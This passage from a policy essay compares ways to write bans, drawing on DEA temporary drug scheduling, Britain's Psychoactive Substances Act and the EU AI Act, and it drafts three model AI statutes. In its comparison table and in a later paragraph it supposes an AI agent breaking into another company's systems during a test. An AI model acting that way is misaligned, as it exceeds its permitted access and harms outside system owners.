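The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can put a drug on Schedule I, the strictest list, for two years if this is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". It must give 30 days' notice, and it can add a third year while it works on a permanent listing (Congressional Research Service, *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances*, 2026). Nobody can challenge the order directly in court. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this power in 1991, noting that the statute limits when the agency may use it and that a defendant can still contest the order at a criminal trial.

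The DEA is now using this power on 7-OH, an opioid-like compound that petrol stations and smoke shops sell in concentrated form. Kratom, a Southeast Asian tree, contains traces of it. In 2016 the agency announced that it would list two kratom compounds, including 7-OH, but withdrew the plan after many people objected. On 6 July 2026 it published new notices, which do not cover kratom that contains very little 7-OH. An order against three related compounds took effect 51 days later, according to DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026). The controls on 7-OH itself will begin on 9 December, 156 days after the notices, EconoTimes (2026) reports.

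That is faster than the eleven months between the Grok scandal and the start of the EU's ban on nudification, but the DEA had been thinking about 7-OH for ten years. The power's real advantage was letting the agency act before a product was on sale. The DEA had found no sales of one of the three related compounds, only a website that planned to sell it, but listed the compound anyway to avoid leaving a loophole.

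A temporary listing can last for years, so its expiry date is a weak safeguard when legislators are afraid to let the ban lapse. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily put a whole class of chemicals on Schedule I, covering any unlisted substance that differs from the opioid fentanyl by one or more of five changes to its structure. Congress extended the order several times and made it permanent in July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). The DEA apparently could not make the listing permanent itself, because it must make findings that Congress doesn't have to make, and the class includes thousands of chemicals, many with unknown effects.

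It is unclear whether the fentanyl order worked. *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that police came across fewer fentanyl variants that the DEA had not listed individually, but did not determine why. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* reports that federal courts sentenced only two people for trafficking in the class in fiscal year 2019 and one in 2020, with several cases pending. The order may have deterred chemists from inventing new variants. Dealers may also have found ordinary fentanyl good enough, since the number of people sentenced for trafficking it rose from 895 in 2019 to 3,639 in 2024.

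The order also risked covering harmless or useful chemicals. One research organisation pointed out to GAO that naloxone, which reverses overdoses, is structurally similar to controlled opioids. The DEA approved all 28 applications to study the class, with a median wait of about two months, but some researchers told GAO that getting every approval for Schedule I research can take more than a year.

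Defining the class broadly did not stop the market from changing either. In 2026 GAO described a rise in overdose deaths from fentanyl mixed with veterinary tranquillisers such as xylazine. Overdose medication does not counteract these tranquillisers. Xylazine is not an opioid, so no definition based on fentanyl's structure would have covered it.

#### Banning everything except a short list

Britain tried the broadest design in the Psychoactive Substances Act, which since 26 May 2016 has banned the supply of any substance that alters a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The exceptions include alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs that an older law already controls. The government wanted to end the "cat and mouse" game in which makers changed a drug slightly after each ban. The Home Office's *Review of the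 Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) examines the results.

| Measure | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 16 to 59 who used the drugs in the past year, England and Wales | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| The same, aged 16 to 24 | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| New substances that British laboratories identified in a year | 8 | 8 |
| Deaths involving the drugs in a year, England and Wales | 42 | 30 |
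| Deaths involving the drugs in a year, Scotland | 125 | 304 |
| Adults in treatment for the drugs in prisons and other secure settings, England | 3,609 | 4,816 |

The Act did best against open sales. Within six months, 31 shops had closed and police had identified another 332 retailers that no longer sold the drugs. Of the 104 British websites that the National Crime Agency had counted selling them before the ban, only three were still active by August 2017, although 17 had moved elsewhere in the EU. Prosecutors brought just 272 cases by early 2018 and won 183 convictions. So the Act worked largely because its wording made clear to ordinary shopkeepers that they could no longer sell the drugs.

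Some of the credit belongs to older law. All the shops in Northern Ireland had reportedly stopped selling the drugs before the Act took effect, because police and Belfast City Council had used existing consumer protection regulations against them.

Street dealers took over much of the trade. The Home Office nevertheless concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims, apart from stopping suppliers from making new drugs to get around bans. In *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), Transform, a group that campaigns for the legal regulation of drugs, described the same findings as an admission of extensive failure. The survey figures support the Home Office on drug use among adults in general, while the prison and Scottish figures are closer to Transform's view. Most of the Scottish deaths involved etizolam, a sedative, usually together with drugs such as heroin, so they may have had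 little to do with the Act.

A general ban should have removed the reason to invent new substances, although the count of them rests on a small and changing set of samples. The Home Office suggests that makers may still invent them because they also sell to countries that use lists, and because the older law has heavier penalties, so a British dealer still gains by selling substances that are not on its list. An AI law would face the same problems if it fined listed uses more heavily than unlisted ones, or if vendors designed their products mainly for other markets.

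The broad ban also hindered temporary listing. In December 2016 the government's drug advisers recommended a temporary order against etizolam. The minister refused because the order would have taken the drug out of the 2016 Act and so ended the offence of possessing it in prison. Etizolam went onto the permanent list six months later.

Some dealers argued in court that the nitrous oxide they sold for parties fell under the exception for medicines, and others that it didn't meet the definition of a psychoactive substance. The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments, in 2017 and 2018.

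A general ban with listed exceptions suits a category with few harmless members. People take few legal substances to change how they feel, and the government did not have to amend the exceptions in the period the review covered. A ban on all AI would need thousands of exceptions, but the design can work for a narrow category. The EU's new ban on sexual deepfakes is a small example, since it covers all realistic sexual images of identifiable people except those they have consented to.

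### The mixture already in the AI Act

The AI Act uses several of these designs for different groups of systems. Article 5 is a closed list, but Article 112 requires the European Commission to assess every year whether the list needs amending and report to the Parliament and the Council. Adding a ban still requires a new law, as the nudification ban did.

Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Under Article 7 the Commission can add a use by delegated act if it falls within one of these areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The 2026 amendments did not change this power. Their official text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), goes from Article 6 directly to Article 10.

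A companion chatbot for lonely people fits none of the eight areas, unless it does something like reading emotions from a user's face or voice. The Commission could not add such chatbots, however harmful they proved to be, because adding an area requires legislation. The Commission can also use delegated power to loosen the law. A new Article 2(13) requires it to decide by August 2027 where it can relax the requirements for AI in certain products because other EU safety law protects people at least as well.

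Article 82 is an open clause, but it covers only high-risk systems that comply with the Act and still endanger the public interest. An authority that uses it must consult the national body that protects fundamental rights and inform the Commission, which then decides whether the measure was justified. Under this clause, the authority can force changes to one product but can't ban a practice across an industry. It can't use the clause against the companion chatbot because the chatbot isn't high-risk.

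So the Act is more flexible about systems it already regulates heavily than about those nobody thought to list. EU lawmakers had a reason for this, since they don't want officials inventing bans. But if a new kind of harm falls outside Article 5, Annex III and Article 82, an authority has to look to other laws.

Article 2(11) lets national governments fill one of these gaps by passing rules on employers' use of AI that protect workers better than the Act does. Hungary could, for example, ban employers from scoring morale from staff emails, which the Commission's guidelines allow. Belgium had no such freedom with combined offers, because the blacklist was meant to be the same in every member state.

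### Three one-sentence statutes

Suppose a legislature wants to write its AI ban in one sentence. It knows about emotion inference at work and the scraping of faces, but like the EU's original drafters it leaves out nudification and has never heard of AI agents. It could write:

- A closed list: "No company may test, sell or use an AI system to infer employees' emotions or to build a facial recognition database by scraping images."
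- A public-interest standard: "The regulator may forbid a company to test, sell or use an AI system when the public interest requires it."
- A list with a residual clause: "No company may test, sell or use an AI system to infer employees' emotions, to build a facial recognition database by scraping images, or in any other way, whether or not similar to these, that the regulator has forbidden in a published order, valid for two years, after finding on evidence that it causes or is likely to cause serious harm to people who cannot reasonably avoid it and that no milder measure would prevent that harm."

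All three cover testing, so the result doesn't turn on an exemption for research like the EU's.

| | Closed list | Public-interest standard | List with a residual clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employer infers its staff's emotions | Unlawful from the first day | Lawful until the regulator forbids it | Unlawful from the first day |
| An app undresses people in photographs | Lawful until the legislature amends the list | The regulator can forbid it at once | The regulator can forbid it when it has evidence of serious harm |
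| An agent breaks into another company's systems during a test | Not covered, though hacking law may apply | The regulator can stop the tests | The regulator can stop the tests if safer testing would not be enough |
| An official dislikes a harmless new product | The official has no power over it | The regulator can forbid it, and the company has to sue | The regulator lacks the evidence for an order, and the company should win if it sues |
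| Likely ground of challenge | What a listed word covers, or free speech | Too little guidance from the legislature, or poor reasons from the regulator | Whether the evidence supports the findings |

The list with a residual clause does reasonably well in every row, but it has drawbacks that the table doesn't show. It is the longest of the three and gives lawyers the most to argue about. Its findings also change what the regulator can do, as nudification shows. If an app does nothing but undress people, only a ban will stop the harm. If a general image generator can also do this, filters may be enough, and the regulator would have to require them before it could ban the product. EU lawmakers drew much the same line in Article 5(1a) after months of negotiation. In the United States, a company could challenge a ban under any of the three statutes on free speech grounds.

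The agent is a harder case. The owner of the other system could not reasonably have avoided the break-in, but if the agent did no damage, the regulator would have to show that serious harm was likely next time. The company could reply that the regulator should let it keep testing the agent on machines with no internet connection, and that would probably be the right outcome. Under the public-interest standard, the regulator could stop all testing of agents, including the tests companies need to make them safer.

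The harmless product could be a chatbot that makes fun of a government minister. A regulator with a public-interest standard could claim that ridicule undermines trust in public institutions. The company would have a strong free-speech case, but its chatbot might be off the market until a court agreed. Under the residual clause, the regulator would have to argue, in a document that a court could read, that ridicule is a serious harm. It could still threaten an investigation, and an order made in bad faith would stay in force during the lawsuit unless the statute suspended it. Only a closed list with precise items avoids this problem.

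The residual clause would face another objection in the EU, where the legislature has to settle the essential elements of a law itself. The two-year limit and the required findings would help answer it, since the Court of Justice accepted similar limits on the power of the financial regulator ESMA to ban short selling. An AI regulator could copy how ESMA has used a related power. In July 2018 ESMA imposed a three-month ban on selling ordinary investors binary options, which are all-or-nothing bets on prices. It renewed the ban three times and let it lapse in July 2019, when most national regulators had adopted their own bans.

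None of the three statutes clearly protects Budapest Bank's customers, whose moods the bank analysed without telling them. The closed list covers only employees. The public-interest standard would protect the customers if the regulator chose to act. Under the residual clause, the regulator would have to show that ranking callers by anger does them serious harm, and it probably couldn't. The legislature could change "serious harm" to "harm", but that would also make it easier to ban the chatbot that mocks the minister.
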